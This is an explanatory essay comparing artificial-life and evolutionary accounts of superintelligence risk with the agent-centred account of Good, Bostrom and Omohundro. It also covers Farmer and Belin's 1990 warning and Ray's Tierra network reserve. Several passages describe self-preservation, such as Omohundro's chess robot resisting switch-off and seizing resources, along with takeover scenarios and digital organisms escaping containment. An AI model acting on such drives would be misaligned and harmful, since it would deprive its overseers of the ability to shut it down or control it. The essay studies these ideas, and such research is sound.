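# How artificial life and open-endedness researchers have argued about superintelligence risk

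## Artificial life and the agent-centred account of superintelligence risk

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of life-like behaviour through building software, robots or chemical systems that show it. Open-endedness research grew out of this field and studies how a system can keep producing new things indefinitely. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every domain. The best-known arguments that such a machine would endanger humanity are about a single rational agent pursuing a goal. Artificial life researchers have usually approached the danger through evolution, ecology and populations. They have done so since at least 1990, when physicist Doyne Farmer and co-author Alletta Belin warned that artificial organisms might become "the ugliest terrestrial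 disaster". *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) likens the excitement of those years to today's debates about artificial general intelligence, and describes the field's later predictions as more modest.

### How the field began

The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field of artificial life and organised its first workshop, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1987. In *Artificial Life*, his manifesto for the field, he points out that biology has only one example of life to study. All known organisms use carbon chemistry and share a common ancestry, so biologists cannot easily tell which features any living thing must have and which are accidents of history on Earth. Since alien life is unlikely to become available for study, Langton proposed building further examples, and he called the larger domain of possible life "life-as-it-could-be".

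He had a precedent in the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s asked what logical organisation would let a machine reproduce. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating on a pond among spare parts, which it could assemble into any machine it was given a description of. If it is given a description of itself, it builds a copy, but the copy has no description and so cannot reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a device that duplicates the description and attaches the duplicate to the offspring. The machine uses the same description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, and biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways. Von Neumann then rebuilt the scheme, which requires no intelligence, on a grid of simple cells, each with 29 possible states and each changing state according to its neighbours.

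Langton contrasted this approach with the artificial intelligence of his day. *Artificial life*, a 2003 review by the philosopher Mark Bedau, describes the typical symbolic AI program as a central controller that has access to the state of the whole system, makes decisions one after another and can change any part directly. An ALife model has no such controller. The researcher writes rules for many simple parts, each of which responds only to its surroundings, then runs the model and watches how the whole behaves. In the interview *A Dynamical Pattern* (1996), Langton explained the difference using flowing water. Physicists can describe a flow as a whole with the Navier-Stokes equations, but the motion comes from collisions between molecules, and a programmer can reproduce it by simulating those collisions.

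That contrast is now much weaker, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are also parallel and distributed. Bedau recognised this similarity early. *Artificial Life*, Bedau's handbook chapter for philosophers, identifies a difference that has held up better: neural network researchers typically want a system to settle on a solution, whereas many ALife researchers want one that never settles.

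### Darwinian conditions

Evolution by natural selection depends on reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success, which this literature calls the Darwinian conditions. It does not depend on what the evolving things are made of. Godfrey-Smith (2007) compares several standard statements of these conditions in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. In textbook author Mark Ridley's version, natural selection follows automatically in any population that meets them.

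A population of computer programs can meet them. Suppose every program in a computer's memory consists of these three lines:

1. Find a free stretch of memory as long as this program.
2. Copy this program into it, instruction by instruction.
3. Start the copy running and return to line 1.

Because line 2 duplicates the parent, offspring resemble their parents. If the computer occasionally miscopies an instruction, the population varies. Most errors will break the program, but a few will make it copy faster, and its offspring will inherit that speed. Memory is finite, so once it fills up, something must delete old programs, and the faster copiers take most of the vacated space. Tierra, a system built by the biologist Thomas Ray, works roughly this way. Ray's programs are digital organisms, meaning self-copying programs that mutate and compete for memory or processor time.

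Godfrey-Smith works through a case that shows how strong the effect is. Type A splits in two every day and type B every two days. Let $l(x)$ be the chance that an individual reaches age $x$ and $m(x)$ the number of offspring it has at that age. The daily growth factor $\lambda$ of each type then solves

$$1=\sum_x \lambda^{-x}\,l(x)\,m(x).$$

For A this gives $\lambda = 2$, and for B it gives $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each type, ten days of unhindered growth produce 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B, even though every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring. Godfrey-Smith uses this case to argue against definitions of natural selection that count offspring and ignore time, because they exclude the case although it is plainly natural selection.

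In his account, variation need not be random, and within biology it makes no theoretical difference whether a human breeder or the wild does the selecting, though people often assume otherwise on both points. If he is right, an engineer's deliberate redesign can supply variation for selection just as a copying error can. Langton cared more about the distinction between human and natural selection. He classed the usual genetic algorithm as artificial selection because a programmer writes down a criterion and the computer breeds whichever candidates score best. In the systems that interested him, no one states a criterion, and a program's fitness depends on what the other programs in memory are doing.

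### From open-ended evolution to open-endedness

A population can meet the Darwinian conditions and still stop producing anything new once it reaches a good design. Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour, as life on Earth appears to have done for some four billion years. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) trace the phrase to ALife papers of the 1990s and collect several competing definitions. Some require endless novelty, others the possibility of unlimited growth in complexity.

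Novelty alone turned out to be too cheap. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, describe a very simple model by Arend Hintze that generates new entities indefinitely, all of them statistically much alike. They therefore ask for the ongoing generation of *interesting* new entities and interactions, and admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective. They list three further kinds of open-ended evolution:

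- Evolution of evolvability, in which a lineage becomes better at adapting.
- Major transitions, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as one.
- Semantic evolution, in which meanings shift, as with the tags that users combine on web services.

The seven authors could not agree that this was the best way to divide the subject, and expected someone to replace it.

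In the same overview, Packard and colleagues explain why the field dropped the word "evolution" from its broader term, "open-endedness". Human technology also keeps producing new things, and one of the studies they review tracks how new clusters of industry appear in patent records. Such processes need not be biological, or even Darwinian. Open-endedness came to mean the general property of a system that keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable. This wording follows a formal definition that AI researchers published in 2024. Those researchers also claimed that any artificial superhuman intelligence would need this property, which took the subject well beyond ALife.

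Soros and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody was close to fully solving the problem of building open-endedness, and noted that the field had no agreed measure of it. Researchers continue to work on deliberately small models, such as Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into an essentially arbitrary number, to assign a fitness to both single entities and clusters of neighbours. Because clusters can grow, so can the range of possible things to select from. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) treats models of this family as minimal cases of evolving complexity.

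### The agent-centred account

The rival, agent-centred account of AI risk draws little on artificial life research. In this account, one highly capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests. Different people contributed its three main parts over about half a century.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. The passage does not specify how fast these steps would come. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control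 it. The Bookmate excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes that condition, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits it, which changes the meaning of the sentence. Good was still hopeful, and thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent mind would not necessarily be wise, and so might not be docile. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a mind could use this skill to count grains of sand as well as to pursue a nobler goal. The thesis is about what is possible and does not predict which goals engineers will actually produce. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014)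 stresses the same limit in the version of the thesis in Bostrom's book.

The step from a strange goal to a dangerous machine is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case first. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies "drives" and means by the word only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. His example in a 2008 conference talk, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, later published as a transcript, is a robot built to play chess:

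- A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it has reason to resist the switch.
- A robot with a different goal would also stop playing, so it has reason to protect its goal from change.
- More computing power, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, so it has reason to acquire them, whoever they belong to.

Omohundro says it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, logical rules or genetic algorithms. He argues that natural selection removes irrational behaviour only where a competitor is already exploiting it. A machine that inspects and rewrites itself can look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet, so he expects it to come closer to the ideal rational agent than evolved creatures do.

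Bostrom added better technology and greater intelligence to the list of useful means, and showed that modest goals do not obviously make an agent safer. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it really has 32. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to the problem, explained the danger under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It argued that a machine might take scarce resources that humans need and use them for something else.

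The argument relies more than it may appear to on there being only one such agent. Bostrom's starkest conclusions concern a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rival. He concedes that where an agent may face others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". He also remarks that software agents able to copy themselves and trade memories might form something closer to a "functional soup" than a society of individuals. He did not develop either point there, and both lead to questions that ALife studies. Much later work still centres on the single agent, as reflected in the title of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

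### Who objects, and to what

The ALife community is the people who publish in the journal *Artificial Life* and in the proceedings of the field's conferences. Langton, Ray, Bedau and Packard belong to it. Good, Omohundro and Bostrom wrote for other readers, as have many people who use evolutionary arguments about AI. The community is small. Its professional body, the International Society for Artificial Life, dates from 2001, and the organisers of ALIFE 2025, the annual conference, promised exhibitors "more than 400" participants. The workshop announcement *Societal Outreach Initiatives for Artificial Life Workshop at ALIFE2025 (Kyoto, Japan)* asks whether the field has a "marketing problem", since its influence remains largely academic. The question of what machines might do to life was on the field's agenda early, though. The 14 grand challenges in Bedau's 2003 review include evaluating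 the influence of machines on life's next major evolutionary transition and establishing ethical principles for artificial life.

Members of this community, and outsiders arguing from evolution, have raised four objections to the agent-centred account.

1. Danger comes from replication and not from intelligence. A thing that copies itself with variations can do great harm while being stupid, as viruses do. Langton said in 1996 that if people built robots able to refine their own materials and construct varying offspring, nobody could predict what their descendants would do to ours. Omohundro's chess robot also copies itself onto other machines, but it does so for the sake of chess. The disagreement has practical consequences. If the goal drives the copying, engineers should get the goal right. If copying comes first, a well-chosen goal in the first machine may not survive selection among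 its descendants.

2. Machines lack motives. Animals cling to life because ancestors that did not left fewer offspring, and a designed machine has no such ancestry. Bostrom grants the premise: an artificial mind, he writes, need not care in the least about food, rivals or young. He gets self-preservation out of the goal instead, as does Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a short post that repeats the chess example. To answer them, a critic has to deny that the machine pursues goals in the relevant sense. The objection also sits badly with the worry about replication, because selection among self-copying machines could supply the very motives that design left out.

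3. Ecology makes takeover unlikely. No species runs an ecosystem, and each depends on others for what it needs, as AI systems depend on people for electricity and repairs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a magazine essay in this vein, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*. Bostrom's concession about rivals gives the objection a foothold. But a species can die out without anything having taken over, and Langton reported that the ecologies in his colleagues' computers typically held steady for a while and then collapsed.

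4. Open-ended systems have no fixed goal to align. Omohundro and Bostrom both assume an agent with a final goal that it protects from change. An algorithm that searches for novelty has no final goal of that kind, and an evolving population has no single place where one could be stored. This might be good news, since nothing would be bent on converting the planet into paperclips. It might equally leave safety researchers with nothing to correct.

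## Farmer and Belin's 1990 warning about artificial organisms

For a symposium marking his 60th birthday, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann asked the speakers where their work would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, answered in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990). They expected that people would by then have built organisms able to reproduce and evolve, and that this would probably be the most significant event since human beings appeared.

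Farmer was an insider who gave the closing summary at the 1987 workshop and co-edited the proceedings of the second artificial life conference, where he and Belin republished the paper in 1991. The warning was something of a side interest for him, though. At that conference he spoke about networks of chemicals that help produce one another, as the Apple researcher Larry Yaeger noted in *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990).

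### Computer viruses as near-life

Farmer and Belin doubted that any single property distinguishes living things, so they listed eight. A living thing is a pattern rather than a particular lump of matter, since a body replaces most of its cells many times over. It reproduces, stores a description of itself, runs on energy from outside and responds to its surroundings. Its parts depend on one another, it withstands small disturbances, and its lineage can evolve. They thought of life as a matter of degree.

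Computer viruses in 1990, which mostly travelled on floppy disks, had the first six properties. They used their host's energy supply, as biological viruses do. They fell short on the last two, because a random change to a virus's code almost always destroyed it and human programmers wrote the new strains. Farmer and Belin expected that someone would eventually create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve.

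Farmer and Belin already had a confined example of evolving programs in VENUS, a simulation by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues based on a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory. In VENUS the programs also mutate, and each stretch of memory receives a steady supply of "resources" that programs need to run. Where resources were plentiful, simple self-copying programs appeared from a partly random start. Yaeger was less impressed, saying that Rasmussen never got self-sustaining organisms from a raw mixture of instructions and saw waves of change only after setting the starting conditions by hand.

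Programs in VENUS cannot reach the computer's operating system, and Farmer and Belin state that all responsible artificial life researchers contain their programs in this way. They offer no evidence for this claim and name no body that could have enforced such containment. A few years later, Ray proposed releasing digital organisms like those in Tierra onto a network.

### Why they thought it unavoidable

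Farmer and Belin thought artificial life would emerge whether or not anyone studied it, because it would be profitable. They cited a NASA summer study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon, build copies of themselves and catapult the metal into orbit for a space station. The study estimated that the starting equipment would weigh 100 metric tons. Because the machines would then multiply, the return on the initial investment would be almost unlimited. Farmer and Belin also pointed to the factories on Earth that built Macintosh computers with hardly any human labour.

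These examples do not justify the word "unavoidable". The lunar mine existed only on paper, and a factory that builds computers does not reproduce itself. The examples also show a demand for machines that reproduce, not for machines that evolve. A mining company would profit from exact copies but have little use for copies that varied.

Their other reason does not depend on anyone wanting the result. They compared computer networks to agar, the jelly on which biologists grow bacteria. They argued that patterns that spread by taking over a medium's resources turn up wherever the medium can hold a lot of information. Computer viruses had already done so, and in the autumn of 1988 one brought computing to a standstill at many American universities and national laboratories.

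### Evolution under conscious control

The most original part of the paper is about the speed of evolution. Culture evolves the way the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed animals do, by passing on what each generation acquires. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not have longer-necked young, but people teach their children what they have learned. Farmer and Belin attribute the pace of human history to this difference, with people reaching the Moon within perhaps fifty thousand years of acquiring language.

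Artificial organisms would extend the same process to bodies. Their genetic material would be computer code, which is easy to read and edit. In Farmer and Belin's version, the giraffe decides that its offspring would do well with longer necks and engineers them accordingly. They expected this to happen in two steps:

1. People edit the machines' designs for commercial purposes, much as they already revise the blueprints of cars.
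2. As the machines become more intelligent, control over the designs passes to the machines themselves, which become "self-modifying, autonomous tools".

Good's intelligence explosion involves the same loop, but it starts with a machine that already surpasses every human. Farmer and Belin's machines only need to be good enough to edit their own code, and their loop also involves a population that reproduces.

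The claim about speed is sound, since foresight finds improvements faster than blind guessing does. But the argument is weak on the transition between the two steps, because Farmer and Belin explain how machines would become able to control their own designs and say much less about why their owners would let them. This matters because as long as people edit the designs, they also choose which ones survive. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to a later evolutionary argument about AI, adds that the more evolution is directed by intelligent agents, the less typically Darwinian it becomes. If so, we cannot assume that machines that evolve by design will be as selfish as animals.

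### The forecasts so far

Farmer and Belin dated the necessary hardware by a short calculation. They put the brain at $10^{10}$ neurons, each handling 100 bits a second, which gives

$$10^{10} \times 10^{2} = 10^{12} \text{ bits per second.}$$

Computers had been growing about 1,000 times more powerful every twenty years, or doubling about every two years. On that trend, a computer would match the brain by about 2025. Farmer and Belin also expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as in 1990. They admitted that their estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but on an exponential trend such an error would shift the 2025 date by only twenty years.

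The hardware arrived earlier than Farmer and Belin forecast. Graphics cards for home computers passed $10^{12}$ operations a second in about 2008. A single data-centre AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, enough to cover even the thousandfold error. Such a chip may still not be "comparable" to a brain, because the calculation counts neurons and ignores the thousands of connections each one makes. Farmer and Belin also thought biologists might read the whole human genome by 2000, and a working draft appeared in June of that year.

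Farmer and Belin were more cautious about software, which they expected to be the bottleneck. Programs would have to learn from experience, write other programs, pursue goals in loosely specified settings and add to themselves as needed. They thought artificial life "should fully emerge" by the middle of the 21st century if only a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing, but could take much longer if progress came piecemeal. The abstract gives a wider range of fifty to a hundred years, or 2040 to 2090. AI systems now do much of what they said software would need to do. No known machine or program keeps itself going and evolves without human upkeep, so the main forecast remains unresolved.

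Events have not happened in the order the paper expected. Farmer and Belin thought that life probably required less than a brain, and that the computers of 1990 might already be powerful enough to simulate a bacterium's information processing. They therefore expected crude self-reproducing tools to come first and human-level intelligence to evolve from them later. Instead, engineers trained highly capable systems that do not reproduce themselves but are copied by companies. Capability has so far come before self-replication, and it is still unknown whether capable systems will start to replicate and evolve. Biologists who revived the warning in 2026 described the situation in roughly these terms.

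### Competition, weapons and succession

Farmer and Belin say only that artificial organisms that reach human level "may engender competition with humans". They do not say what the two sides would compete for, or why humans would lose. They describe a military danger in more detail. Armed forces would want artificial organisms for battlefields and satellites. Once self-reproducing weapons exist, a government that changes its mind may be unable to dismantle them. They observe that nuclear disarmament was hard even though warheads do not reproduce.

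Farmer and Belin take their example from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*. Two powers on a distant planet put defensive satellites into orbit. Each learns to jam the other's signals, so both give their satellites more independence, and because lifting material into space is expensive, they make the satellites self-reproducing. The satellites evolve into a ring of hostile organisms that neither power controls. Each step in the story is a sensible response to the one before. The machines don't need to be superintelligent, and they don't need goals that their makers failed to foresee, since the makers built the machines to attack. This example is a much better argument than the paper's general remark about competition. Farmer and Belin propose a treaty to suppress such weapons before anyone builds them, but they were not optimistic about getting one.

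Even so, Farmer and Belin do not want artificial life stamped out. No species lasts forever, they argue, and humans may be the first to create their own successors. These may be cold and malevolent if people do the job badly, or "glorious, enlightened creatures" if they do it well. Shunning artificial life without deeper thought would, in their view, show "a shallow anthropocentrism". They compare humans to the parents in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, whose children acquire telepathy and become strangers to them. The parents are proud of what their children will do and sad that they cannot take part.

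Neither of these two arguments is strong. The fact that species have always died out does not make the next extinction acceptable to those who would die in it. The hope that great intelligence "might result in enlightened behavior" relies on a link between intelligence and good aims, which Bostrom later denied in his orthogonality thesis. But Farmer and Belin did write "might", and they plainly thought a bad outcome possible. They also admitted to being deliberately provocative.

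The paper's most serious omission is that it never explains how to give an artificial organism good aims. Farmer and Belin write that people will shape its "innate drives" "at the outset, at least", but they don't say how, or ask whether those drives would survive the process they have just described, in which each generation rewrites the next. A machine that can redesign its offspring's body can presumably change its offspring's drives too. Omohundro's later argument that machines protect their goals would help here, provided that people had set the right goal to begin with. Farmer and Belin have no equivalent argument, so they propose very few steps despite their call to "take steps now".

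### Moravec and Drexler at the 1987 workshop

Two speakers at the first workshop, Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, had already taken different positions, which they published in its 1989 proceedings. Neither was mainly an artificial life researcher. Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Drexler was known for *Engines of Creation*, a popular book on building machines out of molecules.

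Moravec (1989) called his chapter *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. The phrase "genetic takeover" comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who also spoke at the workshop. Cairns-Smith suggested that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, which grow, break apart and may pass on their defects. In his theory, organic molecules at first only helped the crystals multiply, but later became able to copy themselves and replaced the clay. Tim Tyler's web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith* collects accounts of the theory. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected it because nobody had convincingly shown heredity in clay, but Moravec used it only as a pattern for how one kind of replicator can replace another.

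In Moravec's version, human genes play the role of the clay. People began storing information outside their genes long ago, first in memories and libraries and then in computers, and every year machines do more of the work to maintain that culture. Once machines can handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988), human DNA "will find itself out of a job". In another passage, also collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he says that what awaits us "is not oblivion", although humanity has by then been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In the profile *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt reports that Moravec expected robots to become as smart as people by 2040 and then displace them, but was not worried because he thought the robots would love us.

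Moravec made a bolder forecast than Farmer and Belin. *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (Yaeger, 1987) reports that Moravec expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 to 50 years, by 2007 on a supercomputer and by 2037 on a personal computer. By 2007 the largest supercomputers comfortably exceeded the ten trillion operations a second that Moravec thought a brain required, but none could think like a person because the software was missing, as Farmer and Belin had warned it might be. All these forecasts were also far beyond what researchers could do at the time. According to Yaeger, nobody at the workshop could suggest how to build a simulated ecology that would evolve beyond what its programmer had specified.

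Drexler questioned whether machines that reproduce would evolve. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) reprints his summary of the argument. He argues that for a lineage to evolve, its members must often survive small, uncoordinated changes to their structure and stay competitive after each one. Organisms can do this because they descend from organisms that could, but designed machines generally cannot. Fitting a wider pipe in an engine, for example, also requires changing the fittings, valves and supports, and random errors will almost never make all those changes together. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) quotes his conclusion that building a molecular replicator able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

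If Drexler was right, engineers could have self-reproducing machines without the hazard that worried Farmer and Belin, and Freitas and Merkle turned the idea into design rules. Under their rules, a replicator should copy its instructions exactly and check them for errors before building anything. It should not exchange instructions with other replicators, as bacteria exchange DNA. They also report a worry from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a badly made robot arm might build more arms with the same fault, passing it down the generations even though the blueprint never changes. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* raises another difficulty. Evolution works on the instructions, and if these are suitably compressed, changing a single digit could resize the pipe and all its fittings at once.

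Farmer and Belin agreed with Drexler that ordinary programs break at the slightest change and so can hardly evolve. Drexler thought engineers could simply leave out the ability to evolve, but Farmer and Belin called making self-reproducing patterns robust enough to evolve "probably the central problem" of their field. Artificial life researchers were therefore trying to remove the brittleness that would make replicators safe.

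Drexler's argument also covers only unplanned changes. He writes in his summary that designed systems can change more freely than organisms, because a designer can alter many parts at once and learn from intermediate versions that don't work. Farmer and Belin's giraffe and Moravec's self-improving robots are designers in this sense. Brittle code protects against miscopied instructions, but it doesn't stop a machine that understands its own design from improving it.

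## Tierra and the proposal to let digital organisms loose on a network

Farmer and Belin had said that the central problem of artificial life was making self-reproducing programs robust enough to evolve. Thomas Ray, a rain forest ecologist at the University of Delaware, solved much of it soon afterwards. His Tierra programs could often still reproduce despite random errors in their code, and some of the altered programs began to exploit others. Ray then proposed running such programs permanently on thousands of networked computers.

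### How Tierra works

Tierra's main safety feature is a virtual computer, which Ray wrote in software to imitate a machine nobody has built. According to the journalist Steven Levy's 1992 book on the field, Langton and Farmer suggested this design because programs that evolved in a computer's own machine code might reach real networks. Ray (1991) gives the same reason in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, where he writes that a virus whose code kept changing would be hard to eradicate. Tierra's organisms are programs for the imaginary machine, so the real computer treats them only as data, like the text in a word processor's file.

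The virtual computer also let Ray design a language that tolerates errors. In the game on which VENUS was based, instructions contain numbers, which by Ray's count makes about $10^{11}$ instructions possible. Tierra has 32, each written in five bits, so flipping any bit produces another valid instruction. Its programs also find code by pattern instead of by numbered address. To reach code marked 1100, a program specifies the complementary pattern, 0011, and searches nearby memory for the match, much as one molecule binds to another whose surface fits it.

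Ray wrote the first organism by hand. This "ancestor" is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce. A run goes as follows:

1. Ray places one ancestor in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions.
2. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, works out its length by subtraction and reserves a block of memory that long.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and the copy starts running on a virtual processor of its own.
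4. A routine called the slicer gives each program a short turn of processor time.
5. The system flips bits at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions it executes and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 it copies.
6. When memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up when they make errors, so old and faulty programs tend to go first.

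The memory fills after about 400,000 instructions, which took around two minutes on Ray's laptop. From then on, a new program fits only if another is removed. Each program can write only to its own block and the one reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run its neighbours' code.

### Parasites, resistant hosts and shorter copiers

Hayles reports in *Narratives of Artificial Life* that Ray would have felt lucky if his first overnight run had produced a program one or two bytes different from the ancestor. The run had produced a whole ecology by morning.

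The best-known parasite can arise from one flipped bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the program. A flip in instruction 42 turns the first pattern into the second. The altered program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those instructions, so its offspring lacks the copying code. The offspring cannot reproduce on its own, but when it is close to an ancestor, its search for 1100 reaches the ancestor's copying code, and it runs that code.

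The parasite does not directly harm its host, but a 45-instruction program takes less time to copy than an 80-instruction one, so parasites crowd out hosts. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

In a longer paper on Tierra, Ray describes an arms race that took about a billion instructions:

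| Length in instructions | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 79 | Resists the 45-instruction parasite, which soon disappears among such hosts |
| 51 | Lives as a parasite among the resistant hosts |
| 80 | Captures the processor of any parasite that runs its copying code, and that processor then copies the captor |
| 61 | Reproduces only beside similar programs, which pass control to one another |
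| 27 | Captures control as it passes between two of the 61-instruction programs |

Programs that needed no host also became much shorter. The shortest had 22 instructions and took 146 steps to reproduce, against 839 for the ancestor's first copy. With equal processor time and unlimited memory, one such program would multiply to about fifty in the time the ancestor took to copy itself once. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently because no small change improved the design further. One very long run produced a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, a technique programmers call loop unrolling.

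This shrinkage depended on Ray's choice to give every program equal turns, which let short ones finish first. When he gave longer programs proportionally more time, populations stayed near the ancestor's length for hundreds of millions of executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions long. In one run that favoured large programs, some grew past 23,000 instructions.

### Exploitation without a motive

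Nobody programmed these organisms to be selfish. The parasite executes much the same code as its parent, and it runs a neighbour's instructions only because its search ends in a different place. It has no goal and cannot predict the results of its actions. Short programs that borrow copying code leave more copies, so parasites became common and took processor time from other programs. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, acquires resources because they help it play chess.

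Ray writes that the organisms "invent their own fitness functions", as Langton had wanted. For example, resistance to parasites is of little use where there are no parasites. But Ray made parasitism possible by letting programs run one another's code, which this particular parasite had to do to reproduce.

Hayles argues that words such as "parasite" and "mother cell" encourage readers to imagine creatures with purposes, when Tierra itself displays a bar chart of how many programs there are of each length. People find the "strategies" afterwards by reading the code. Her warning about purposes is fair, but whatever words we use, a captured processor does start copying a different program.

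Exploitation sometimes helped preserve variety in Tierra. Ray started one population with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite and repeated the run, 16 kinds survived, including the parasite. But in other runs, the 80-instruction programs that captured parasites drove the parasites extinct and took over the whole memory. The Tierra results therefore do not support a general claim that ecology prevents takeover.

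### A nature reserve on the internet

In the summer of 1994 Ray brought two proposals to the fourth artificial life conference, one to protect rain forest in Costa Rica and the other to create a reserve for digital organisms on the internet. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) sets out the second in full. By then Ray was working at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto.

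Ray hoped to start a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago that produced most of the main types of animal. In the original Tierra, very short programs that copied themselves quickly always beat complex ones. A network would be a more varied environment, because volunteers would run Tierra in the background on spare processor time, which would differ between machines and increase at night, when their owners were asleep. A program able to sense these differences and move could keep relocating to machines where it was night. In 1994 the California Academy of Sciences reported Ray's estimate that a single computer complex enough for the purpose would have cost 300 million dollars.

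Ray did not want to specify what evolution should produce. He argued that someone who knew only algae could not imagine corn or guide algae towards it. He proposed that people instead search the reserve for useful organisms, as their ancestors had found silk moths and wild grasses. Companies would capture promising programs, breed them, "neuter" them so that they could not multiply, and sell them.

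The safety case relied on the virtual machine. Tierra itself does not mutate, reproduce or spread, so it runs only where someone has installed it. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, an organism that requests a network address gets the nearest address belonging to a participating machine, and it cannot reach a computer's disk. Ray also promised strict limits on network traffic. He compared the system to email, which carries messages from people who are "beyond control, and sometimes actually malicious" without causing trouble, since the messages are only data. Ray (1996) even claimed "absolute security".

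The comparison with email became less reassuring within a few years, when viruses such as Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread around the world in email attachments. Data is harmless only until a program runs or mishandles it. Ray's commercial plan would also have weakened the barrier, since he suggested translating neutered organisms into code that ran directly on customers' machines. The safety of those products would have depended on the neutering and on preventing further mutation.

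### The doubts about security

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the plan. He joined Ray and other researchers at a workshop in 1995, where they spent much of their discussion on how people might misuse the reserve. A hacker might introduce an organism that secretly did a large computation, such as breaking a code, on thousands of volunteers' machines. Ray thought such an organism would die out, like bananas planted in a rain forest, because the extra work would slow its reproduction. Others thought a talented programmer might design one that survived, and everyone agreed that a hacker could keep the organism going by flooding the reserve with copies from fake machines. They also noticed that a tool for measuring a distant machine's speed might reveal whether its owner was using it.

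The public most often feared that the organisms would escape. Workshop participants unanimously dismissed this as unrealistic because the virtual machines confined the organisms.

That verdict came from discussing the design rather than testing it. Shimomura knew Tierra only in general terms. *A network experiment* (Ray, 1995) records that Ray had arranged a trial network for him to experiment on, but Shimomura did not want to do so during the workshop. Most of the people who gave the verdict were also connected with the project. Ray drafted the report of the meeting, and the Santa Fe Institute and Sun paid for most of those who attended.

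For programs as small as Tierra's, the workshop was probably right, since a few random changes are very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the software that runs them. But Ray wanted the reserve to produce programs of vast complexity, and the safety case would have been weaker if he had succeeded. Selection would have favoured anything that gained processor time, so thousands of machines running for years would have amounted to a long search for bugs in Tierra.

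### What the network experiment achieved

Seven institutions offered about 130 machines for the 1995 trial, more than Ray used. Eleven came from the Free University of Brussels. One of the contacts there was Luc Steels, who three decades later co-wrote a warning about AI systems that evolve. In April 1996, Ray's group completed the first organism fully able to use the network. It had 320 instructions, four times as many as the original ancestor, according to *The Network Ancestor*.

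The later experiments began with an organism of ten "cells", which were parts of one program running at the same time. Two cells handled reproduction and eight handled sensing (Ray and Hart, 1999, *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*). Each sensory cell gathered data about a different computer, and together they chose the best place to send the offspring. Ray counted two cells as different types if they executed different instructions. The organism started with two types, and the experiment would succeed if evolution produced more.

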